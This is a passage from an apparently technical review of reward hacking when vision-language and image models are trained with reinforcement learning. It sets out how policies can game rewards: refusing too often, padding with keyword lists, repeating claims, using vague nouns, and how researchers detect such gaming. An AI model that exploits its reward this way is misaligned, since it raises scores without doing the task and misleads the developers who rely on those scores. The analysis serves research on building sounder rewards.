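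- **R1** checks only whether the response contains a refusal phrase, and whether refusing was right for that request.
- **R2** gives the refusal check less weight and adds up to 3 points for using the words of a reference answer.
- **R3** adds credit for words on a list of things visible in the image, and a penalty for words found neither on the list nor in the reference answer.

A VLM wrote the lists before training, with about 19 entries per image, and a program matched the words. The lists are therefore pseudo-labels.

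R1 rewards refusal too much. Refusing a risky request scores 6 points more than answering it, while answering a harmless one scores only 3 points more than refusing it. A policy therefore scores higher on average by refusing whenever the chance that a request is risky is above one third. R1 also gives every answer to a harmless request the same basic credit, even if the answer describes the image wrongly.

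R3's visual terms have a different weakness. With their weights included, they add up to

0.75 × √(listed words used / words on the list) − 1.6 × (unsupported words / content words)

Suppose the list has 20 words and a response has 10 content words, 6 from the reference answer and 4 from neither the answer nor the list. The visual terms total −0.64. If the policy adds 10 words from the list, the credit rises to 0.53, and the penalty falls to 0.32 because unsupported words make up a smaller share of the response. The visual terms then total +0.21, a gain of 0.85, while the longer response loses about 0.1 to R3's length penalty. The added words don't have to help with the request or even form a true statement, since "the lamp is under the table" scores the same as "the lamp is on the table".

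#### How Yao and colleagues measured hacking

A larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, classified each response as hacking or not, given the image, the request and the reference answer. The hacking rate is the share of responses it flagged.

The hacking rate is the share of all responses that the judge flags. The newly rewarded failure rate is the share flagged among only those responses that the training reward scores higher than the responses of the model before reinforcement learning. If the judge flags 80 of 320 responses, the hacking rate is 25%. If the reward rose on 100 of the 320 and the judge flags 40 of those, the newly rewarded failure rate is 40%. Bad responses are then more common among those whose reward rose than among all responses.

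Yao and colleagues found this pattern for R1 and R2 at both the smallest and the largest size, and they conclude that reinforcement learning creates new failures. The measure does not fully support this conclusion, because it does not account for whether the earlier model also failed on the same request. Their direct comparisons are better evidence. After training with R1, the smallest model's responses fell in quality by an average of 0.98 points on a ten-point scale. Even for the 32-billion-parameter model, the judge rated 54.9% of responses worse than the earlier model's.

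#### Whether the visual evidence made hacking worse

| Model size | Hacking rate with R1 | With R2 | With R3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

The hacking rate is higher with R3 than with R2 at every size. Yao and colleagues attribute this to the keyword check, which a policy can satisfy by mentioning visible things without using them. They contrast this result with a test on chart questions, where Qwen3-VL-235B judged during training whether the image supported each response. Adding this check lowered the hacking rate from 10.0% to 8.5%. They conclude that visual evidence helps only if the verifier is reliable.

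The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The safety test has 320 requests, and R2 and R3 differ by 7 to 11 responses, so any one of these differences could be chance. The agreement across four model sizes is more convincing, although all four use the same requests. The clearest difference is when the data include ambiguous requests, which raises the smallest model's rate from 30.6% to 36.7%, an increase of about 31 of 512 responses.

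Another problem is that the judge's instructions list five signs of hacking, all of which concern generic answers, needless refusals or excessive caution. None mentions padding a response with keywords or inventing visual evidence, so the higher rate can't confirm that the policy exploited the keyword list.

The comparison with charts changes the task as well as the verifier, and the judge's version of R3 has no separate penalty for unsupported words. A more serious problem is that Qwen3-VL-235B both judged the chart responses in training and evaluated the results. The appendix on evaluation describes this model as never used in training, but the appendix on rewards lists it as the training judge for charts, so the description holds only for the safety task. Although the two prompts differ, a policy that has learned to satisfy a judge may also score higher with that judge under another prompt.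 The paper does not give the size of the chart test. If it also had 320 questions, the fall of 1.5 points would be about five responses.

A fairer test would use both verifiers on one task and have people, or an unrelated model, grade the responses.

#### The effect of the algorithm

Yao and colleagues also compared training algorithms under a deliberately bad reward, which gave 5 points for one exact refusal sentence and −1 for any response without an apology or refusal. GRPO had a hacking rate of 48–53% across three model sizes, compared with 67–68% for RLOO. RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other rollouts in the group from each rollout's reward and usually does not divide by the standard deviation.

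If one rollout in a group of eight scores 5 and the rest score −1, its advantage is 6 under RLOO but 2.65 under GRPO. GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation magnifies small detector errors, but it also limits the effect of an extreme reward. GRPO slowed the exploitation but did not prevent it.

### Repetition under a visual perception reward

In Perception-R1, Xiao and colleagues reward the policy for stating facts about a geometry diagram, such as "GE = 10". To collect these facts, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro solve each problem and kept the solutions with correct answers. A language model then extracted the visual facts from each solution. During training, another language model checks whether the policy's response states each fact accurately, and the reward is the share of facts stated accurately. This judge does not see the image, and the method uses no detector.

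Adding this reward made the policy repeat itself more, which hurt its reasoning, so Xiao and colleagues added a penalty for repeated sequences of words. They don't explain why repetition increased. The reward resembles recall and doesn't penalize extra text, so repeating a fact would raise the reward if it gave an imperfect judge another chance to find that fact. A perfect judge would give no extra credit for the repetition, and the reward can't exceed 1.

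The next table gives average accuracy over eight tests, calculated from the published scores.

| | No repetition penalty | Repetition penalty |
|---|---|---|
| No visual perception reward | 50.6 | 51.7 |
| Visual perception reward | 51.6 | 53.0 |

The penalty adds 1.4 points alongside the visual perception reward and 1.1 points without it, so most of its benefit has little to do with that reward. These scores also don't show how much text the policy repeated, so this is the least certain of the three cases.

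### When the policy can change the picture

A VLM that describes a photograph can change only its words, but an image generator can also change the picture that the detector examines. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained the generator Janus-Pro with the detector Grounding DINO as the reward. The generator moved towards simple scenes centred on the requested objects, which are easier to detect. It also produced distorted and duplicated objects, which the detector seldom penalised. Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one with such flaws. The detector gave both images the same score in 143 pairs, scored the clean one higher in 46 and scored the flawed one higher in 13.

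It is less clear whether the detector reward made the images worse overall. Several measures of visual quality fell during training, but in a separate evaluation the trained generator scored higher on realism than the untrained one (0.41 against 0.36). Distorted objects also appeared with every other reward Hong and colleagues tried.

In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot policy to open the middle drawer. The reward came from Robometer, a learned model that compares camera images with the instruction, without a detector. The success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the rate of opening the wrong drawer rose by 10.9. When the reward came from the simulator's record of success instead, the success rate rose by 13.9 points and the wrong-drawer rate by only 1.6.

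Robometer gave successful attempts an average score of 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures 0.61, while the average over all attempts was 0.32. Wrong-drawer failures became more common because they scored far above average, though slightly below successes. This agrees with the simplified analysis by Shang and colleagues.

The survey by Wang and colleagues treats tampering with what an evaluator observes, for example by exploiting the camera angle, as a separate category. A VLM reasoning about a fixed image cannot do this, but it can choose which parts of the image to mention, which may have an effect similar to drawing a simpler scene.

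### Signs that a policy is exploiting its reward

The most direct sign that a model is raising the reward without getting better at the task is a reward that rises while an independent measure of the task does not. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026), a VLM judged whether a simulated robot had completed an assembly task. The predicted reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task.

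The robot with the drawers would have passed this test, because its success rate rose along with its errors. Robometer's overall accuracy also looked good. It scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time. Against wrong-drawer failures alone, the figure was only 54%. These made up about 17% of the initial policy's failures, and the rest were mostly attempts that made little progress, which Robometer easily scored low:

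0.17 × 0.54 + 0.83 × 0.91 ≈ 0.85

A detector's overall accuracy can hide the same kind of weakness, for instance with absent objects that suit the scene.

Luo and colleagues therefore propose a check before training. A developer runs the initial policy, labels its responses by outcome, and scores them with the planned reward. If a harmful outcome scores higher on average than the responses it could replace, training will probably make it more common. The prediction was right in all nine of their studies, and they made it before training in seven. In one of these, the policy had to stack a particular cube, and training raised the share of attempts that stacked the wrong one from 20% to 69%.

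A developer could run the same check on a detector-based reward by comparing the average score of invented objects with the average score of all the objects the policy names.

#### Early saturation

The reward curve can show signs of hacking. When Xiao and colleagues replaced their 32-billion-parameter judge with smaller ones and kept the rest of the training the same, the visual perception reward rose quickly and then levelled off. They took this as a sign of severe hacking. Test scores support this interpretation, since the policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter judge did worse than the untrained model on two mathematics tests.

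| Judge during training | MathVerse | MathVision |
|---|---|---|
| no training | 47.4% | 25.1% |
| 7 billion parameters | 46.1% | 24.2% |
| 32 billion parameters | 54.3% | 28.6% |
| 32 billion parameters, with 20% of its verdicts reversed at random | 50.6% | 27.4% |

The small judge did more harm than a good judge with a fifth of its verdicts reversed. It may have been wrong more often, or its errors may have been systematic, which would let the policy learn to exploit them.

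Giving the judge the image did not solve the problem. When a 32-billion-parameter VLM scored each response against the image, without the list of facts, its reward levelled off after about 100 training steps. From then on, the policy answered fewer training questions correctly than it did with the original reward. A fixed list of facts may be harder to exploit because it gives the judge a narrower question to answer.

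An early plateau in the reward can mean that the model is hacking it or that the task is easy. Growing response length, the sign of hacking in VLM-R1, is also ambiguous. A list of boxes should not contain many more boxes than there are objects in the image, but a chain of reasoning may get longer because the reasoning is more careful. Both signs are useful mainly as reasons to inspect the responses.

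### What a detector-based reward would permit

No experiment described so far shows a policy exploiting a detector while reasoning about a fixed image. Even the comparison behind the claim that Argos reduces hacking only tested what happens without the detector's check. But the reward formulas permit several exploits, and researchers have observed some of them with other rewards.

| Strategy | Why it could raise the reward | Status |
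|---|---|---|
| name every object on a list | absent objects cost nothing | demonstrated with human-drawn boxes |
| repeat statements | the checker gets another chance to accept them | observed with a language-model judge, predicted for detectors |
| make fewer claims | the detector has fewer chances to miss something | predicted, with indirect evidence |
| mention only large objects | the detector finds them more often | predicted |
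| use vague nouns | a broad name fits more of the image | predicted |

The omission rule would lead models to make **fewer claims**. The odLength results point in this direction, though they come from training with human-drawn boxes. At 32 billion parameters, training with odLength raised precision from 57.3% to 74.0% but recall only from 47.6% to 48.7%. Shen and colleagues suggest that the penalty made the policy more cautious. Recall still rose at every size they tested, so the policy did not find fewer objects. The hallucination reward that Mañas and colleagues tested did lower recall on COCO, but it used no detector and selected sentences from an unchanged model.

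**Mentioning only large objects** would raise the reward when the detector often misses small ones. The simple scenes in Hong and colleagues' experiment are the closest demonstration of this. A reward for correct answers should limit this strategy when the question is about a small object, because a policy that ignores the object is less likely to answer correctly. It does not discourage the policy from leaving out small objects that don't affect the answer.

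The effect of the reward on **vague nouns** is harder to predict. Suppose an image shows a jeep, and the detector accepts "vehicle" 95% of the time and "jeep" 60% of the time. If the reward is +1 for an accepted noun and −1 for a rejected one, "vehicle" averages 0.90 and "jeep" 0.20. Both words are true, but the policy would learn to use the less informative one. Some detectors may favour specific names instead, as SAM 3 did with camouflaged animals, so the policy's wording might not become vaguer.

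Researchers could test these predictions by training a policy with a detector-based reward and comparing its responses to thoroughly labelled images before and after training. They would need to measure the number of claims, the size of the named objects and how specific the names are. They could then repeat the training, changing only the detector. If the policy's habits also changed, the detector's errors would be the likely cause. The nearest existing experiment is SENTINEL's comparison of detectors, but it used preference pairs for captions instead of reinforcement learning for reasoning, and it measured only hallucination.

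## What hallucination benchmarks show about these rewards

Training on detector checks has greatly reduced the number of invented objects in captions but has hardly changed scores on HallusionBench, a broader test of visual hallucination. The clearest example is SENTINEL, which uses two detectors to build preference pairs. Its results are easy to misread because two of the tests have similar names.

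### HallusionBench and Object HalBench

**HallusionBench** contains yes-or-no questions about charts, maps, photographs and optical illusions. Many questions come with a control, an edited version of the image that changes the right answer. For example, a question might be whether Cairo is drier than London according to a chart that shows less rainfall in Cairo. The edited chart swaps the two bars. A model that answers from general knowledge would say "yes" both times and be right only once. A language model usually grades the answers, and the most common score is the share of all questions answered correctly.

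**Object HalBench** compares the objects named in a model's detailed descriptions of photographs with COCO's human annotations. Suppose one caption correctly names a keyboard and a cup but also names a mouse that isn't in the photograph, and a second caption correctly names a dog and a couch. One of the two captions contains a hallucinated object, so the response-level rate is 50%. One of the five mentions is hallucinated, so the mention-level rate is 20%. Lower is better for both rates.

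"HallBench" in a results table usually means HallusionBench. Readers who are unsure can check whether the column gives an accuracy or a hallucination rate.

Three other tests appear often in this literature:

| Test | Task | Main scores |
|---|---|---|
| POPE | answer "Is there a [object] in the image?" | accuracy and F1 |
| CHAIR | describe COCO photographs, often 500 of them | share of captions with a hallucinated object, and share of mentions that are hallucinated |
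| AMBER | describe 1,004 images, and separately answer questions about objects, attributes and relations | hallucination rates and coverage (the share of present objects named) for captions, F1 for questions |

POPE's scores are also affected by the errors in COCO's labels described earlier.

### SENTINEL's results on LLaVA-1.5

Peng and colleagues tested two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 before and after SENTINEL training.

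| Test | 7B before | 7B after | 13B before | 13B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object HalBench, captions with a hallucinated object | 52.7% | 4.3% | 46.0% | 3.3% |
| Object HalBench, mentions that are hallucinated | 28.0% | 2.6% | 23.0% | 1.9% |
| AMBER, captions with a hallucinated object | 35.5% | 14.6% | 31.9% | 11.7% |
| HallusionBench, accuracy | 46.86% | 47.56% | 46.43% | 46.77% |

On Object HalBench, the 7B model went from about 158 faulty captions in 300 to 13. On HallusionBench, which has 1,129 questions, it went from 529 right answers to 537, and the 13B model gained about 4. The 7B model's net gain of 8 would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if no more than 12 answers changed in total, for example 10 that became right and 2 that became wrong. Peng and colleagues do not report how many changed.

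The hallucination rate fell by 59% on AMBER and 92% on Object HalBench, though both tests measure invented objects in captions. Some of the improvement on Object HalBench may depend on its images and categories.

### Why the gain does not carry over

SENTINEL's training pairs differ in whether two detectors can find the objects in a sentence. Object HalBench measures almost exactly this, with human labels in place of detectors. HallusionBench rarely does. It includes questions such as whether two lines are the same length or which bar in a chart is taller, which a detector can't answer, and SENTINEL's training data contains captions of photographs, not answers to questions.

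AMBER's questions fall between the two, because they cover both whether objects are present and properties that SENTINEL's detectors do not check.

| Kind of question | F1 before (7B) | F1 after (7B) | Change (7B) | Change (13B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| existence | 82.4 | 88.7 | +6.3 | +7.6 |
| number | 69.9 | 74.8 | +4.9 | +7.4 |
| attribute | 64.0 | 67.6 | +3.6 | +2.6 |
| state | 57.7 | 61.3 | +3.6 | +0.6 |
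| relation | 67.7 | 70.6 | +2.9 | +6.6 |
| action | 81.1 | 82.1 | +1.0 | +0.4 |

Both models improved most on existence, as expected. But they also improved on number, and the 13B model improved on relations almost as much as on existence. This may be because training changed how readily the models say "yes", which would affect every kind of question. We can't tell from the F1 scores alone whether this happened.

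LLaVA-1.5 may also be too weak for a small improvement to show up on HallusionBench. Random guessing gets about half of yes-or-no questions right, and LLaVA-1.5 does no better. Peng and colleagues also applied SENTINEL to five newer models, generating new training data with each one.

| Model | Object HalBench, captions with a hallucinated object | HallusionBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 15.3% → 5.0% | 36.73% → 37.80% |
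| LLaVA-1.6-13B | 13.7% → 4.0% | 41.10% → 41.36% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 15.3% → 2.3% | 41.28% → 42.16% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 14.3% → 4.8% | 51.55% → 53.41% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 15.0% → 4.7% | 52.00% → 52.08% |

After SENTINEL training, HallusionBench accuracy rose for all seven models, counting the two versions of LLaVA-1.5 separately, by an average of 0.7 points. SENTINEL probably helps slightly on this benchmark, since seven gains out of seven would be unlikely if training had no effect, although the gains are not fully independent because all the models answered the same questions.

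The newer models also started with far fewer hallucinated objects, so SENTINEL had less to remove. LLaVA-1.5 came out in 2023 and even Qwen2.5-VL dates from early 2025, so a method that helps them may do less for today's leading models.

### Methods that use no detector

Peng and colleagues compare SENTINEL with other ways of training LLaVA-1.5-7B on preference pairs. HA-DPO uses GPT-4 to correct and rewrite the model's captions. RLAIF-V splits each response into smaller claims and uses open VLMs to score them. TPO replaces each topic in a response with the best or worst alternative that the model itself generates.

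| Method | Source of the preferences | Object HalBench, captions with a hallucinated object | AMBER, captions with a hallucinated object | HallusionBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 52.7% | 35.5% | 46.86% |
| HA-DPO | GPT-4 | 37.0% | 30.9% | 47.74% |
| CLIP-DPO | image-text matching | not reported | 16.6% | not reported |
| RLAIF-V | open VLMs | 7.8% | 15.7% | 35.43% |
| TPO | the model's own alternatives | 5.6% | 20.5% | 40.12% |
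| SENTINEL | two detectors | 4.3% | 14.6% | 47.56% |

Training can greatly reduce invented objects without a detector. On AMBER, RLAIF-V, which uses no detector, hallucinates in about 11 more of the 1,004 captions than SENTINEL, which uses one. CLIP-DPO does only slightly worse than RLAIF-V. The average share of hallucinated objects per caption is slightly lower for RLAIF-V (2.8%) than for SENTINEL (2.9%).

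SENTINEL's clearest advantage is that it did not damage the model's other abilities. With RLAIF-V, the model answered 129 fewer HallusionBench questions correctly, far too large a drop to be chance. It also lost about three points each on VQAv2 and TextVQA, two general tests on which SENTINEL's scores hardly changed. RLAIF-V's 35% accuracy on HallusionBench is well below guessing, which suggests that the model leaned towards wrong answers or gave answers that the grader could not accept. Peng and colleagues give no breakdown that would show which.

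The amount of training is a more likely cause than the lack of a detector, because HA-DPO uses no detector and still gained slightly on HallusionBench. RLAIF-V trained in four rounds of four epochs (passes through the data), while SENTINEL trained for one epoch on short pairs in the model's own words. However, the methods differ in too many ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of any one difference.

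### How much scores vary between papers

Peng and colleagues give no error bars for their hallucination scores, but a later paper provides a partial check. In *Context Blindness in DPO*, Ko, Park and colleagues (2026) retrained LLaVA-1.5-7B on SENTINEL's published data with the same kind of loss. They found hallucinated objects in 5.9% of captions, compared with the original 4.3%, a difference of about five captions in 300. HallusionBench accuracy was 47.48%, one question lower than in the original. The main result held up, but differences of one or two points on Object HalBench are too small to rank methods.

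Ko and colleagues then tried to improve on SENTINEL, whose pairs include the preceding text of the caption. They found that removing this text barely changed how strongly the trained model preferred the better sentence. They added one loss term that rewards a stronger preference with the preceding text than without it, and another that keeps the preference correct when the text is missing.

| Training | LLaVA-1.5-7B, Object HalBench | LLaVA-1.5-7B, HallusionBench | Qwen2-VL-2B, Object HalBench | Qwen2-VL-2B, HallusionBench |
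|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 52.7% | 46.86% | 16.1% | 51.11% |
| DPO without the preceding text | 27.4% | 47.83% | 6.0% | 51.37% |
| SENTINEL's loss | 5.9% | 47.48% | 2.5% | 51.55% |
| with the added terms | 4.8% | 47.03% | 1.6% | 52.08% |

As invented objects became rarer across the three trained versions, HallusionBench accuracy fell slightly for LLaVA-1.5 and rose slightly for Qwen2-VL. Reducing invented objects evidently does not always improve answers on HallusionBench. Ko and colleagues describe the last drop in invented objects for Qwen2-VL, from 2.5% to 1.6%, as a 36% reduction, but if the test again used 300 captions, the difference is only about three captions.

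HallusionBench scores are also hard to compare between papers. Before any extra training, Qwen2-VL-2B scored 41.28% in Peng and colleagues' test and 51.11% in Ko and colleagues' test. This gap of almost ten points is more than ten times SENTINEL's average gain. The choice of grader may explain part of it. Peng and colleagues switched to GPT-4o as the grader for their newer models and warn that the results are not comparable with their main table. A HallusionBench score is therefore useful mainly when compared with a baseline from the same paper.

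### Argos on hallucination tests

Argos rewards the policy for placing points on the objects it names, so it applies to reasoning instead of captions. Tan and colleagues tested it on HallusionBench, CounterCurate and SugarCrepe. CounterCurate tests left-right and up-down relations, and SugarCrepe tests whether a model can tell a true caption from a slightly altered one.

The table includes two earlier reasoning models for comparison: Video-R1, trained to reason about images and video, and ViGoRL, trained to write locations in its reasoning. The last three rows come from the small experiment described earlier, which separates the parts of the reward.

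| Model | HallusionBench | CounterCurate | SugarCrepe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, no extra training | 45.8 | 61.4 | 85.2 |
| Video-R1 | 41.4 | 63.6 | 79.9 |
| ViGoRL | 46.1 | 67.9 | 79.1 |
| Argos, main model | 49.7 | 85.3 | 86.4 |
| small experiment, answer reward only | 48.0 | 82.5 | 86.7 |
| small experiment, answer and spatial rewards | 48.7 | 81.9 | 87.5 |
| small experiment, all three rewards | 49.1 | 81.9 | 88.0 |

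The main model gained 3.9 points on HallusionBench and 23.9 on CounterCurate, but most of this improvement does not seem to come from the detector. In the small experiment, the version with no visual reward scored 82.5 on CounterCurate. All three versions in that experiment were first trained on examples of reasoning with marked locations, and that training and the answer reward account for nearly the whole gain.

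Adding the spatial reward raised the HallusionBench score by 0.7 points, or about eight questions, lowered the CounterCurate score by 0.6, and raised the score on the third benchmark by 0.8. Tan and colleagues attribute the drop on CounterCurate to its questions being much simpler than those in the other two tests. But those questions are about position, where one might expect a reward for accurate locations to help most.

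These differences are too small to interpret with confidence, since Tan and colleagues report single scores without error bars. The main model scored lower on SugarCrepe than every version in the small experiment, even though the small experiment used a smaller training set and fewer training steps. Tan and colleagues graded HallusionBench in the small experiment with GPT-4.1 because the usual grader, GPT-4 Turbo, was no longer available. They warn that this may have raised scores, so the rows from that experiment are best compared with each other.

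Another reason for doubt is that the baseline, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scored 45.8 here but 52.0 in Peng and colleagues' test. That difference is larger than the main Argos model's gain.

### When the reward and the test use the same labels

A hallucination score is weak evidence of better perception if the reward was calculated the same way. *Supplementary Materials for "VES-RFT"* describes a method whose reward calculation closely resembles that of a hallucination score. The method trains with GRPO and uses human labels, not a detector.

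One of the reward's two parts measures how much the image reduces the policy's uncertainty. For the question "Is there a mug in the image?", suppose the policy gives "yes" a probability of 0.5 without the image and 0.95 with it. Its uncertainty, measured as entropy, falls from 1 bit to 0.29 bits, so the image has clearly influenced the answer. The answer may still be wrong, because a policy can become confident about a mug that isn't there.

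The other part therefore checks correctness, and it does so with the benchmarks' own scoring rules. For captions, the formula is

reward = 1 − CHAIR_i − CHAIR_s

with negative results set to 0. CHAIR_i is the share of mentioned objects that are hallucinated. For a single caption, CHAIR_s is 1 if it contains any hallucinated object and 0 if it contains none. One false object is enough to bring the reward down to 0, and a caption without any gets 1. The correctness reward for a caption is thus exactly the test's score for that caption, turned upside down.

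The shared checker is more likely to hide reward hacking than to prevent it, although the supplement presents it as a safeguard. Training and evaluation use the same dictionary of 80 COCO categories, so a policy that learned to write "an appliance" instead of guessing "a microwave" would score better on both without recognising objects any better. Neither would detect an invented lamp, because COCO has no category for lamps. The training captions come only from COCO's training images, which prevents the policy from memorising the test images but not from adapting to the word list.

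The reward for AMBER may also contain an error. It adds credit for a "cognitive alignment" score, which the supplement describes as better when higher. Peng and colleagues define AMBER's cognitive score as the share of mentions that match objects people would typically imagine in the scene, so lower is better. If these are the same score, the formula rewards some hallucinations.

The supplement reports these results on POPE:

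| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 82.0 | 87.0 | 80.4 | 85.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 84.8 | 88.9 | 70.9 | 85.6 |

The F1 gain of almost 15 points for Qwen2.5-VL is not credible. When half the correct answers are "yes", a model with 84.8% accuracy must have an F1 of at least 82%, so the baseline F1 of 70.9 must be wrong or come from a different set of questions. The accuracy gain of about four points is more plausible.

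SENTINEL has less overlap of this kind. It uses no human labels in training, and its detectors accept any object name. But its training images come from Visual Genome, which took its images from COCO's collection, and the description of the training set does not mention removing images that also appear in the test. Object HalBench also checks only common categories, which Grounding DINO detects best, so it would not reveal any errors the model learned in training about rarer objects.

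### Whether captions became shorter or vaguer

A model can lower its hallucination rate by naming fewer objects. AMBER's scoring program also reports coverage, which would reveal this because it measures how many of the real objects the model names. Peng et al. and Ko et al. both report AMBER's three hallucination scores but omit coverage.

Peng and colleagues instead had GPT-4o-mini rate how detailed the captions were. The average rose from 8.21 to 8.32 out of 10 for the 7B model and from 8.29 to 8.40 for the 13B model. However, GPT-4o-mini was given only the captions, so its ratings reflect how detailed the text sounded, not how much of the photograph it left out.

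The AMBER scores allow a rough estimate of how many objects the captions name. If a caption names *n* objects and each is false with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is false is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Before training, LLaVA-1.5-7B has a *p* of 8.4%, and 35.5% of its captions have a false object, which gives an *n* of about 5.0. After SENTINEL training, these figures are 2.9% and 14.6%, and *n* is about 5.4. For the 13B model, *n* falls from about 5.4 to 4.5. These estimates show no sign that captions became very short. They are crude, however, because one hallucination tends to lead to another, which makes *n* too low. The error is probably largest for the models before SENTINEL training, so it could hide a moderate decline.

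The printed examples are mixed. For a photograph of a clock tower, the trained model left out a bird that the original model had apparently invented, and added flags that the original had missed. For a bathroom, the original model listed a bathtub, a sink, a shower, a mirror, bottles, a toothbrush and a cup, while the trained model named only a mirror and two sinks. GPT-4V's description of the same photograph includes a glass shower enclosure, so the trained model seems to have left out a real shower along with the invented objects. Object HalBench would score this change purely as an improvement, though one example can't show how common such omissions are.

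Another result suggests that training did more than remove false sentences. Before SENTINEL, Peng and colleagues tried using Grounding DINO to filter the untrained model's sentences as it wrote. This lowered the share of faulty captions only from 52.7% to 33.5%, compared with 4.3% after training. The filter used just one detector and could not help when all five candidate sentences were bad. But if training made the model more cautious in general, that would also explain the gap. Mañas and colleagues had earlier found that a reward against hallucination lowered recall on COCO without making captions shorter, so this possibility is worth testing.

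Longer captions can distort the scores in the opposite direction. When Ko and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL-2B without the preceding text, the share of captions with a hallucinated object fell from 16.1% to 6.0% on Object HalBench but rose from 35.5% to 39.9% on AMBER. AMBER's average share of false objects per caption still fell, from 6.2% to 4.2%. More AMBER captions probably contained a hallucinated object because each caption named more objects and so had more chances to include a false one. Using the formula above, we can estimate that captions named about 7 objects before training and 12 after.

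### Gains that need no visual evidence

Scores on visual tests can also rise for reasons unrelated to vision. Zhang, Peng and colleagues repeated their experiment with blank training images, described earlier, using two model sizes and three datasets. Geometry3K and MMR1-V0 contain mathematics problems, and CLEVR contains questions about simple computer-generated scenes. The reward depended on the format and the final answer. The table gives average accuracy on four visual mathematics tests, always with the proper test images.

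| Qwen2.5-VL model | Training data | Before training | Trained with proper images | Trained with blank images | Share of the gain that remains with blank images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | Geometry3K | 39.7 | 44.7 | 42.3 | 50% |
| 3B | MMR1-V0 | 39.7 | 48.2 | 46.8 | 83% |
| 3B | CLEVR | 39.7 | 43.2 | 42.2 | 72% |
| 7B | Geometry3K | 50.9 | 53.5 | 53.2 | 86% |
| 7B | MMR1-V0 | 50.9 | 55.3 | 54.8 | 88% |
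| 7B | CLEVR | 50.9 | 51.9 | 52.4 | 142% |

At least half of the gain remained in every case, and almost all of it remained for the 7B model. The 7B model reached 54.2 when trained with random Geometry3K images, slightly higher than when trained with the correct images.

The tests do require vision, since the untrained 7B model's average fell from 50.9 to 29.2 when the test images were blank. The training seems to have improved reasoning more than perception. On MathVerse, which varies how much of each problem's information is in the text, training on Geometry3K raised the 7B model's accuracy by 5.0 points when most of the information was in the text, but by only 0.8 to 1.7 points on the versions that rely most on the diagram.

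None of these four tests measures hallucination, so the size of the effect may differ on hallucination benchmarks. HallusionBench seems the most likely of the tests in this section to be affected, because many of its questions require reasoning about a chart or figure as well as reading it. Object HalBench is less likely to be affected, since better reasoning does little to stop a model from adding a plausible but absent object, such as a cup, to a caption.

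A higher HallusionBench score after reinforcement learning is weak evidence that a visual reward helps unless the same training without that reward produces a smaller rise. Argos includes this control, which reduces the apparent benefit of the location check from 3.9 points to 0.7. A stricter control would keep the location reward but score each predicted point against the mask from a different image. If the gain remained, the detector's output for the correct image could not be its cause. Tan and colleagues do not report this test.

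## Checks that replace or correct the detector

The two main weaknesses of detector-based rewards are that detectors make mistakes and that they can check only objects. Retraining the detector addresses its mistakes. Replacing it with a VLM that reads whole sentences widens the range of claims a reward can check, but this takes more compute, and the VLM also makes errors. Some researchers use no outside models and instead test whether the question can be answered from the policy's own description of the image.

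### Retraining the detector with VALOR

Marsili and Gkioxari built VALOR, a system that answers questions about an image by writing a short program. A language model, Qwen3-8B, is given the question but not the image. It writes a plan in words and then Python code, which can call three tools: Grounding DINO to find objects, a depth model to estimate their distance, and GPT-5-mini to answer simple questions about a cropped object, such as its colour. Any error by Grounding DINO carries through to the answer.

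To correct the detector without human labels, they collected the object names that the programs query and ran Grounding DINO with both of its thresholds lowered to 0.2. This produced too many boxes, which GPT-5-mini then pruned in three steps:

1. It looks at the whole image with every box numbered and labelled, and removes boxes that fit badly or contain the wrong thing.
2. It looks at an enlarged crop of each remaining box, and removes the box if the main object does not match the label.
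3. It looks at the whole image again and removes duplicate boxes.

This left 30,826 boxes on 7,373 images, which they used to fine-tune Grounding DINO.

They checked 100 random samples by hand and report a label precision of 0.45 after the first step, 0.50 after the second and 0.75 after the third. However, they calculate it as

TP / (TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of correct boxes, FP the number of wrong ones and FN the number of missing ones. Ordinary precision leaves out the missing boxes. If the pipeline kept 75 correct boxes and 15 wrong ones and missed 10 objects, this formula would give 0.75, but ordinary precision would be 75/90, or 0.83. The true precision of the labels is therefore at least as high as the reported figure.

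Most of the measured improvement comes from removing duplicates. This matters for counting, but hardly at all for a reward that only checks whether a mug is present, because a second box around the same mug does not change the result. The crop check, which targets wrongly named objects, adds only 0.05. Marsili and Gkioxari give no figure for the boxes before pruning, so the effect of the first step is unknown.

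GPT-5-mini also removes some real objects. It sometimes discards people in a crowd because their boxes overlap, and it rejected some bicycles that were probably too small to recognise in a crop. These labels could reinforce the detector's weakness with small and crowded objects. In one test image, the retrained detector found only two of five basins.

The retrained detector still improved VALOR's answers. Both columns of the table use the same programs, so the whole difference comes from the detector.

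| Test | Original Grounding DINO | Retrained |
|---|---|---|
| CountBenchQA (counting) | 67.6% | 75.9% |
| RoboSpatial (indoor spatial relations) | 61.8% | 69.5% |
| GQA (objects and relations) | 57.6% | 64.4% |
| VSR (true or false spatial statements) | 70.3% | 75.6% |
| Omni3D-Bench (three-dimensional reasoning) | 43.9% | 44.0% |
| average of all eight tests | 58.9% | 63.4% |

About three quarters of the training images came from the training sets of three of the tests, which may have raised the scores on those tests. But none came from CountBenchQA or RoboSpatial, where the gains were largest. Average precision on COCO rose from 48.4 to 48.7, so the detector did not lose its general ability.

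#### A verifier that reads only the plan

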